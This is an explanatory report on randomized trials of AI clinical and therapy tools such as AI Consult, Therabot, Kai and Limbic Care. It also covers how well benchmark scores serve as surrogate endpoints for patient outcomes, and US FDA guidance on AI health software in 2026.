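Penda's groups were uneven in the same way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. Differences in failure rates between clinics are therefore the most likely explanation for the reversal, and the adjusted result is the better guide. But that result depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. The estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average.

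### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. These results make a large harm unlikely, but they are consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

According to the trial's abstract, AI Consult "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims are too strong. The trial did not show a reduction in treatment failure, but that does not establish that there was none. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and by the paper's own account the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

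The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few treatments in primary care could halve the failure rate, since many patients have infections that would clear up anyway. A fall from 2.0% to 1.6% is more plausible, and we can calculate how many patients a trial would need to detect it.

The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

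p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one between p₁ and p₂. With rates of 0.020 and 0.016, a trial needs about 17,300 patients per group.

That would be enough if every patient had a different clinician. But patients of the same clinician tend to have somewhat similar results, so each additional one adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their results. Penda's clinicians had about 91 patients each. If we assume a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9, and each group needs about 33,000 patients, but the trial had about 4,700.

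Such a trial would also need more than 700 clinicians. Running Penda's trial for longer with the same 103 clinicians would not have been enough, because with a correlation of 0.01, about 51 clinicians per group provide no more information than 5,100 unrelated patients (51 ÷ 0.01), however many patients they see. But the correlation is an assumption. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial with a multiplier of 1.5, which would reduce the requirement to about 26,000 patients per group.

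Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in rarer events, such as hospital admission or death, would take more than 100,000 patients. The investigators decided not to extend the trial.

The language model cost about 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so even a small benefit could be worth having. If it prevented four treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost $10 in model use, before the cost of staff and software. Clinicians with the tool also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, although the investigators had not planned this analysis in advance.

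The trial may have underestimated what AI Consult can do. Penda had offered the first version to clinicians across its network in 2024, and in the study of 40,000 visits, clinicians learned to avoid triggering red warnings, so some clinicians in the trial's control group had probably already learned from the tool. The trial also didn't add incentives to follow the advice, so it tested routine use.

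### Four ways of judging the same help in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested similar assistance at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

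The researchers also offered patients tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia if their symptoms and age or sex made the tests relevant. Finally, academic physicians reviewed the written records of 59 patients.

| Source of the judgment | Result |
|---|---|
| Health workers | The feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians | The share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points |
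| On-site physicians | The share fell by 1 point, which was not statistically significant |
| Laboratory tests | No significant increase in the detection of the three conditions |

In response to the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The on-site physicians saw slightly fewer plans with missing drugs or care instructions, but no improvement in diagnoses. They also saw more tests that were unlikely to be useful. The model led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions.

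Abaluck and colleagues chose the academic physicians' 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the patients' original plans as especially harmful or had seen a big change after the feedback. But this selection doesn't explain the disagreement, because the on-site physicians saw errors fall by only 4 points for these same patients, which could have been due to chance.

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians gave more credit than the on-site physicians did to the changes the model had prompted for these patients. They may have understood the long-term risks better because they had more training. Or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study has no patient outcomes that could show which group was right, because for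 ethical reasons the model's advice never affected anyone's treatment.

The study casts doubt on the idea that people will filter out an AI tool's bad advice. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They knew their plans would not be used, though, and might have been more careful if they had been treating the patients themselves.

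### Therapy chatbots against a waitlist

Trials of therapy chatbots measure symptoms directly, so they come closer to patient outcomes than ratings of notes do. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built on generative AI, with 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety disorder or an eating disorder, or were at high risk of one. They assigned 106 people to Therabot and the rest to a waitlist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression, 31% in people with anxiety and 19% in people with eating disorders.

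These are before-and-after figures for Therabot users alone. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that they also improved more than the waitlist group on all three conditions. But as with DaylightRx, using a waitlist for comparison may have inflated the effect. The trial is good evidence that people with serious symptoms will use a chatbot like this and improve, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement the chatbot caused.

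A 2026 trial of another chatbot, Kai, added group therapy as a stronger comparison alongside a waitlist (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) reports that university students with psychological distress who used Kai improved in anxiety, depression, well-being and life satisfaction. HCPLive describes Kai's effect on anxiety as matching that of group therapy.

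This is the most encouraging of the 2026 results for patients. If a chatbot available at midnight helps students as much as weekly group therapy, it could help many who would otherwise get no treatment. But showing that two treatments are equally good is difficult, because investigators must decide in advance the largest difference they will count as equal, then enroll enough people to rule out a larger one. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, the team expected Kai to be "comparable to or exceed" group therapy.

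Kai also has a human support team, which is available around the clock and which the system alerts when a user seems to be at risk, according to a university release on EurekAlert!. The results therefore may not apply to a chatbot without such a team. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, but she and her colleagues were fairly cautious, writing that conversational AI is probably best suited to early help or to use alongside other treatment, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

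### Limbic Care against workbooks

The company Limbic, whose voice agent is part of the FDA's TEMPO pilot, used a more demanding comparison to test its app Limbic Care. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. Of these, 322 got the app and 218 got a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises for worry, low mood or poor sleep. App users worked through the material in conversation with an AI, while the workbook had text, pictures and boxes to fill in.

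Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

The investigators designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points on a 21-point anxiety scale, so they would probably have noticed a substantial advantage. People liked the app enough to return to it, so a lack of use doesn't explain why it didn't reduce their symptoms more than the workbook did. A company that measures success by time spent in its app could therefore see that time rise a lot without any extra benefit to health.

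The same trial can be read more favorably, because the app seems to have done about as well as a workbook of cognitive behavioral therapy exercises, which is a real treatment. That would matter to someone who would never finish a workbook. But the participants knew which one they had received, and without a third group that received nothing, we can't tell how much either one helped.

Some app users also chose longer sessions in which the AI explored their problems and recommended exercises. Their anxiety improved more, but the sessions may not have been the reason, since people who chose them may have differed from those who didn't. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom worked for Limbic, rightly presented this as an idea to test in future.

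*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, pools ten trials that measured depression (1,301 participants) and eight that measured anxiety (1,161 participants). Chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison did, a small to moderate effect that varied a lot between trials. The effect on anxiety was 0.03 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excluded anything larger than about 0.15. Chatbots therefore probably do reduce depression on average, but it is surprising that the same kind of program did almost nothing for anxiety.

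### Chatbots that give health information

A year-long trial in the United States tested a generative AI chatbot about maternal health for pregnant women and new parents. The investigators enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups, gave half of them the chatbot, and sent the other half a children's book every month. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the results, which appeared in JAMA Network Open.

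After 12 months, anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and depression scores by 0.23 points (−1.05 to 0.59). Emergency visits, postpartum checkups, use of effective contraception and sleep also did not differ significantly.

This result is more informative than Penda's, though neither was statistically significant. It makes an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely, on an anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21 and a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. But investigators recruited people because they were pregnant or had a baby, not because they were anxious or depressed. Many may have had few symptoms to improve, and the chatbot could still help those who had more.

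Heavier users of the chatbot had higher anxiety scores. Anxious people may have asked it more questions, or its answers may have made users more anxious. The investigators can't tell which, because people chose how much to use it.

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026) reports a trial with 45 dialysis patients in South Korea. One group used a chatbot that took account of each patient's medical details, another used a chatbot that gave general answers, and a third had standard care alone. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot felt less need for information about drugs and diet than patients with the general one. Their advantage over standard care was smaller and not statistically significant. Patients with the general chatbot may have had more unmet needs than those with no chatbot, but each group had 14 patients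 at the end, so this could easily be chance.

Hwang's study shows why it matters whether a trial includes people without AI. If it had compared only the two chatbots, the personalized one would have looked like a clear success. Other researchers have compared one version of an AI tool with another and left out that third group:

- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, had 2,113 people in China use the same chatbot, half of them after short lessons on how to talk to it. Those who took the lessons showed more awareness of their health needs in the conversations. This is evidence for the lessons, not for the chatbot.
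- In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google researchers compared AI agents designed to prepare patients for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. The design can show which kind of AI prepares people better, but not whether either is better than a list of questions on paper.

Google's medical AI, AMIE, has also been studied with real patients in a primary care clinic, as Schaekermann (2026) describes in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' relationships with their physicians.

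For most people, the realistic alternative to a specialized health chatbot is the general-purpose assistant already on their phone. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. With about 60 people per group, this pilot could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so a bigger trial with the same three groups would be very useful.

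### What the results have in common

| Tool | Comparison | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | Symptoms improved more |
| Kai | Waitlist or group therapy | Symptoms improved, with anxiety results similar to group therapy |
| Limbic Care | Workbook with the same content | No significant difference in symptoms |
| Maternal health chatbot | Monthly children's books | No significant difference in symptoms or use of care |
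| AI Consult | Clinicians without the tool | No significant difference in treatment failure |

AI tools have so far improved what clinicians and users do more reliably than they have improved patients' health. Penda's clinicians wrote better notes and Limbic's users spent more time on their exercises, but neither trial showed that patients did better as a result. The clearest improvements in symptoms came from comparisons with a waitlist.

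Older AI tools had a similar record. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, most published before 2024. The tools fairly consistently improved tasks such as screening and referral, but their effects on patients were limited and inconsistent. Researchers had planned in advance how to measure safety in only two of the studies.

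But five trials of very different products can't establish a general rule. Kai is a partial exception, and Penda's result doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Two weeks may also be too short to see whether better diagnoses improve patients' health, particularly for conditions such as high blood pressure. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more where care is worse. It might help less in a rural clinic with unreliable internet.

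The models are also out of date. AI Consult and Hwang's chatbots used GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o mini. Agweyu and colleagues call their trial a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes and notice problems that GPT-4o missed.

But clinicians' failure to act fully on the model's advice was a bigger obstacle at Penda than the model's mistakes. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial, they rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap between how well models did on their own and how well members of the public did with their help. A more accurate model may not close such a gap if clinicians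 are busy or have already told the patient what will happen next.

A more capable model can also be harder to use if it is slower. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians needed advice before they moved on to the next step, and Penda's engineers got the average response time below three seconds. A model that reasons for a minute might score higher on a benchmark, but its advice might come too late to help the patient being seen.

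In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians worked through written cases using GPT-5.4, conventional resources or any resource they liked. The study took place in April 2026 and used a far more recent model than Penda's, but it involved no patients.

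## When a benchmark score can stand in for an outcome

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, kept the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%).

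The investigators stopped testing both drugs. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint for survival, and the drugs had reduced them in every patient who entered the comparison, yet the drugs caused deaths. EndeavorRx's attention test is a milder example, since scores on it improved while children's symptoms barely differed between the groups.

A hospital that chooses an AI assistant by its benchmark score is using the score as a surrogate for patient outcomes. Medical statisticians have developed tests for whether a surrogate is good enough, and we can apply them to benchmarks.

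### Why a strong correlation isn't enough

A treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome even when the two are closely correlated. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show this with a simple model. Each person has a surrogate score S and an outcome Y, and higher is better for both:

S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

Suppose A is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. X is 1 for half of the people and 0 for the other half, and could represent being in good health to begin with. The correlation between the surrogate score S and the outcome Y is (α² − 1) ÷ (α² + 5), where α is the effect of X on both. If α is 10, the correlation is 0.94, because people who start out healthy do well on both measures. But the treatment raises the average surrogate score by one point and lowers the average outcome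 by one point.

Something similar could happen with AI models. Scores on a medical benchmark may correlate with patient outcomes across models because more capable models do better on both. A developer could then train a model to write longer replies that meet more of the benchmark's criteria. Its score would rise, but patients might have more trouble finding the sentence telling them to go to the hospital.

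### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a valid surrogate, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, summarize. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and a treatment effect on the surrogate has to bring about an effect on the outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect:

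P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, we learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment the patient had. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that this rules out any direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, and any effect through an unmeasured variable. Encainide and flecainide evidently had such an effect, because they harmed patients in a way that a count of extra beats did not capture.

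AI assistants can also affect patients in ways that a benchmark doesn't measure. An assistant might give excellent advice in a tone that makes patients stop asking questions, so two assistants with the same score could have different effects on health.

Prentice's condition also seems hard to check for a benchmark. In a drug trial, investigators can measure both the surrogate and the outcome in each patient. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, notes that a benchmark scores a model's outputs, whereas the outcome concerns the people who use the model, so researchers cannot measure both on the same unit.

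### The trial-level test

A different test avoids this problem by treating each trial as one data point. Researchers collect many randomized trials, plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate in each trial against its effect on the outcome, and fit a line. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more, researchers can use the line to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

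Trial-level R² is the share of the variation between trials in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, calls values above 0.9 excellent and values of 0.25 or less poor.

Researchers can also calculate an R² across individual patients, but a surrogate that is very good at predicting which patients will do badly may still be a poor guide to which treatment is better. Weir and Taylor report that guidance for NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, warns against relying on patient-level association alone.

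Trial-level R² has no obvious cutoff at which a surrogate becomes acceptable. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that statisticians introduced the surrogate threshold effect partly for this reason. The threshold effect is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a real improvement in the outcome, after allowing for the prediction's uncertainty. It is often easier to use than R² because it is in the same units as the surrogate, so a buyer can compare it directly with a new product's result.

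### An invented example

Suppose researchers have run many trials, each comparing two versions of an AI medical assistant. For each trial, they know the difference between the versions' benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference in the percentage of patients who recovered within a month. The numbers here are invented.

The fitted line has a slope of 0.2 and no intercept, so each extra benchmark point predicts an extra 0.2 percentage points of recovery. The prediction error has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so about 95% of real effects fall within 2.94 percentage points (1.96 × 1.5) of the prediction.

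| Gain in benchmark score | Predicted gain in recovery | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.0 point | −1.9 to 3.9 |
| 10 points | 2.0 points | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 15 points | 3.0 points | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 20 points | 4.0 points | 1.1 to 6.9 |

A gain predicts a benefit only if the whole range is above zero. This requires 0.2 × gain to exceed 2.94, so the gain must be more than 14.7 points. The surrogate threshold effect is therefore about 15 benchmark points. If a company's new model scores five points higher, the best guess is a small benefit, but the company can't rule out that fewer patients will recover.

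The threshold depends on how much risk people will accept. If they accept a 10% chance that the new version brings no benefit or does harm, the threshold falls to about 10 points. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 points instead of 1.5, the original threshold falls to about 5 points.

The example leaves out several things that would usually raise the threshold. It treats the slope and the prediction error as known, but researchers would have to estimate both from a limited number of trials. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, an analysis of 18 cancer trials, shows how unstable such estimates can be. Its thresholds, expressed as hazard ratios, ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across subgroups of three to nine trials.

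The new model's benchmark gain is uncertain too, because a benchmark contains only a sample of possible questions. Drug researchers allow for a similar uncertainty by requiring the confidence limit of a new result to pass the threshold, as in *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, a study of breast cancer.

The example also assumes that each additional point on the benchmark adds the same benefit, but the first ten points might help patients a lot and the next ten hardly at all. A model that already scores 90 can't gain 15 points, however much it improves. Passing the threshold predicts only that the benefit is greater than zero. It doesn't show that the benefit is worth the price, or rule out harms that the recovery rate doesn't measure.

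### How a good surrogate for cancer survival weakened

Colorectal cancer is a useful real example because researchers have tested the same surrogate twice. The outcome is overall survival, and the surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Trials can measure the surrogate sooner.

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2007), in *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer*, analyzed ten older trials and found a correlation of 0.99 between treatments' effects on progression-free survival and their effects on overall survival. They then used this relationship to predict survival effects in three other trials, and the actual effects fell within the predicted ranges. To predict longer survival, a new treatment had to reduce the rate of progression or death by at least 23% (a hazard ratio of 0.77 or lower).

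*Individual Patient Data Analysis of Progression-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival* (Shi, de Gramont and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test with 16,762 patients from 22 newer trials. Trial-level R² was only 0.54, and the threshold had become a hazard ratio of 0.57, a 43% reduction in the hazard. Twenty of the treatment comparisons showed a significant effect on progression-free survival, but only eight showed one on overall survival.

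Progression by six months still predicted much worse survival afterwards. But by this period, patients typically lived longer after progression than before it, and many received other effective treatments during that time. A drug's effect in the first few months therefore predicted its effect on survival less well.

The original relationship may also have been weaker than it appeared, because a handful of trials can make a surrogate look much better than it is. When Buyse and colleagues left out one very influential trial, their correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.74. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.55, almost the same as the later result.

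### Applying the test to AI products

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposed a version of the trial-level test for companies that make products with language models. These companies often run an offline evaluation, similar to a private benchmark, before changing a prompt or replacing a model. They can then run an A/B test, a randomized trial that gives some users the old version and others the new one. His October 2026 paper examines when they can skip the A/B test.

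The company first needs a record of earlier changes of the same kind, with the change in evaluation score and the A/B test result for each. Sampling noise makes the relationship between the two look weaker than it is, so Schultzberg subtracts an estimate of the noise. In his main example, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24 without this correction.

The company can then use a new change's evaluation score to estimate the probability that the change will help users. If the probability is high enough, say 90% or more, the company releases the change. If the probability is 10% or less, the company drops it. Otherwise, the company runs an A/B test.

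Schultzberg calculated how often this would save an A/B test for an imaginary customer-support assistant:

| Trial-level R² | Score gain needed for release | Released without a test | Dropped without a test | Still need a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 points | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.9 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

These figures assume that the company knows the relationship exactly and that the effects follow a normal distribution. Even then, with an R² of 0.9, more than half of the changes need a test, because most changes are small and a small gain in the score does not rule out a worse outcome.

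Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of randomized headline tests. He used 183 pairs of headlines and had GPT-4o mini rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often people clicked. After the correction for noise, R² was 0.023. Releasing a headline without an A/B test would have required a score gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so every headline would have needed a test.

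This demonstrates the method but is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. Clear headlines don't necessarily get more clicks, since a headline that gives away the story may leave readers less reason to click. Schultzberg acknowledges this and says an evaluation aimed at engagement might do better. The tests also compared headlines rather than versions of an AI system, and none of the data concerned health.

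Schultzberg's warnings about how the method can fail are more useful for medical AI. One is that a score can track the outcome across different kinds of change without tracking it within any one kind. Suppose that new models usually raise both the score and the outcome, while small prompt edits barely change either. Plotted together, the results would form a rising line even if the score were no help in choosing between two new models or two edits. He gives an example in which R² is 0 for each of two kinds of change but 0.81 for the two combined. A benchmark that separates this year's models from those of 2023 may therefore be useless for choosing between this year's two best.

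The language model that grades the answers can also distort the result. Suppose a new version truly improves by 2 points, but the grader marks good answers as good slightly less often when they are in the new version's style. In Schultzberg's example, a 3-point drop in that rate turns the gain into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Adding more questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

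Finally, a company that stops testing the changes it releases stops learning whether its rule still works. Schultzberg recommends running A/B tests on a random sample of these changes.

A good record of predicting past winners isn't enough to justify skipping tests either. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains that published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of tests that the new web page won. A language model that always picks the new page would be right about 75% to 85% of the time without helping anyone decide which page to use.

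### When a better model brings harder questions

Benchmark results and live trials can also disagree because people change what they ask. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example of two models that help users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model produces an excellent one more often and is also better at difficult requests. Impressed users therefore bring it harder emails, such as one raising a concern about their team's direction. Over two rounds, the better model's success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the worse model.

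A benchmark would favor the better model because it gives both models the same questions, even when a live test that counted usable drafts would favor the worse one. Li shows that the two methods always agree if the benchmark difference is large enough relative to the change in what users ask and to how unevenly the new model performs across tasks.

This problem affects the choice of outcome as well as the choice of benchmark. In a medical trial, the share of questions answered correctly could fall because patients had started asking about more serious problems. Investigators can avoid much of this problem by following everyone in both groups for the same period and measuring their health, regardless of what they asked.

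### Why medical benchmarks can't pass the test yet

To apply the trial-level test to a medical benchmark, researchers would need many trials that compared different AI models on the same patient outcome, along with each model's benchmark score. Nobody seems to have these data.

Most existing trials compare an AI tool with a waitlist, a workbook or ordinary care. These trials can show whether a tool helps, but not how a ten-point rise in its benchmark score affects outcomes. Trials comparing two models would probably have to be larger, because the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a tool and not having one. Penda would have needed tens of thousands of patients per group just to detect a modest benefit from having AI Consult.

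Standards for benchmark makers require much less. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes a checklist on which a medical benchmark can earn up to two points for evidence that its scores relate to clinical performance. Either a small clinical study or a comparison of the models' answers with experts' answers earns both points. That is a sensible start, but neither would show that a model with a higher score improves patients' health.

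Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Colorectal cancer treatment took years to change enough to weaken its surrogate, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. By the time researchers had collected 20 outcome trials, most of the models in them would be obsolete. The relationship between benchmark scores and outcomes might still hold for newer models, but checking would require new trials.

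Once buyers care about a benchmark, developers can also tune their models to score well on it, for example by making replies longer. A relationship between scores and outcomes found in models that weren't trained for the benchmark may not hold for models tuned this way.

A benchmark score that predicts outcomes for one use may not predict them for another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on three kinds of medical task in Chinese. They scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines but between 0.182 and 0.447 on realistic laboratory cases, and their ranking changed from one kind of task to another. If the guideline score can't reliably predict how models rank on a related written task, it is unlikely to predict how they rank by their effect on patients. There is also little room for improvement to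 show up in the guideline score, since no model could gain more than 0.025.

Bad results can be as hard to generalize as good ones. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later applied the result of CAST to people with other heart conditions, although the trial had included only people who had had a heart attack.

AI companies could fairly object that medicine often fails to meet its own standard. A study led by Joshua Wallach at Emory University examined 37 surrogate markers that the FDA lists as possible main endpoints in drug trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 59% of the markers, the researchers found no meta-analysis of trials relating them to clinical outcomes, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*.

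This is a good reason to improve the evidence for drugs rather than accept less for AI. Even a drug trial with an unproven surrogate gives the drug to patients and can record their side effects, whereas a benchmark run involves no patients.

### Where a benchmark may be enough

A benchmark is most useful as a substitute for a new trial when a tool already has good trial evidence and its maker wants to make a small change. Suppose a trial has shown that an assistant helps people with insomnia, and the maker wants to correct an error in one of its explanations. The users, the app and the treatment stay the same, so the change has fewer ways to affect patients without affecting the score. The maker mainly needs to check that the tool hasn't become worse, and a benchmark made from the tool's own conversations could be a reasonable way to do that.

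A benchmark score can stand in for an outcome only if the tool has already been shown to help patients. AI Consult doesn't yet meet this condition, because its trial found better notes but didn't prove better outcomes. The change being tested must also have little effect on the tool's replies. Replacing the underlying language model may take an engineer only a few minutes, but it can alter every reply.

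Small losses can also add up unnoticed if a maker compares each update only with the previous one. Ten updates that each lose one benchmark point lose ten points in total, which in the invented example would mean two fewer recoveries per 100 patients. The maker should compare every update with the version tested in the original trial, and still run new trials of some updates chosen at random.

A benchmark can also be enough when the score is the result people want. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that reads tissue samples. The FDA has accepted one such tool, AIM-MASH, for trials of treatments for a liver disease. If investigators want to know what a pathologist would find in a sample, an AI that accurately reports the same thing can replace the pathologist's measurement.

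Dean and colleagues explain that a model may accurately predict future heart failure from a recording of the heart's electrical activity and still wrongly estimate a treatment's effect, if the treatment changes the risk in a way that the recording doesn't show. They suggest collecting real outcomes for a small number of patients and using them to correct the model's estimates, which would be cheaper than following every patient for years.

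Many everyday tasks are more like reading a tissue sample than predicting heart failure. A clinic that wants its dictated letters typed correctly can learn what it needs to know by measuring an assistant's error rate on a random sample of its own recordings. The same is true of someone who wants a spreadsheet formula that gives the right total. But if the clinic's managers claim that the typed letters also make patients healthier, they need evidence about patients' health.

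## What evidence standards are proposed for AI assistants

In the United States, a company that claims its AI assistant makes patients healthier may need the FDA's permission as well as evidence, because that claim can make the assistant a medical device.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the law treats AI as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness information. The same language model can therefore run inside a medical device and inside an app that the FDA never reviews.

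### What the January 2026 guidance leaves outside

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two kinds of software that often escape device rules.

Decision support software helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. US law already excludes some of this software from FDA review, based partly on whether the clinician can check the basis for a recommendation. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation. A tool like Penda's AI Consult, whose advice clinicians can reject, might therefore avoid FDA review in the United States.

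A chatbot for patients can't rely on this exclusion. The law firm Cooley (2023) explained that decision support for patients or caregivers did not qualify under the previous version of the guidance. Makers of patient chatbots more often stay outside the rules by offering general wellness advice. In 2024, for example, Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives personalized wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. Dexcom said the feature did not need an FDA submission, according to MedTech Dive.

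Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the revisions as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the FDA issued both without asking for public comment. The law firm Covington (2026) saw no fundamental change in the policy on decision support, because the FDA kept many of its earlier rules.

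On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). Makers whose products do count as devices therefore have less official advice on what studies to run.

### No authorized generative AI for mental health

The FDA had not authorized any generative AI product for a mental health condition as of September 29, 2026. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on the website of the app company veisund, checked the agency's list of AI devices that day and found no such product among its 1,614 authorizations. Limbic's therapy agent is not authorized, though patients can already use it through the TEMPO pilot.

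The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any device with generative AI, for any condition. But in December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their clinician. Patients talk to it by voice or text, and its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

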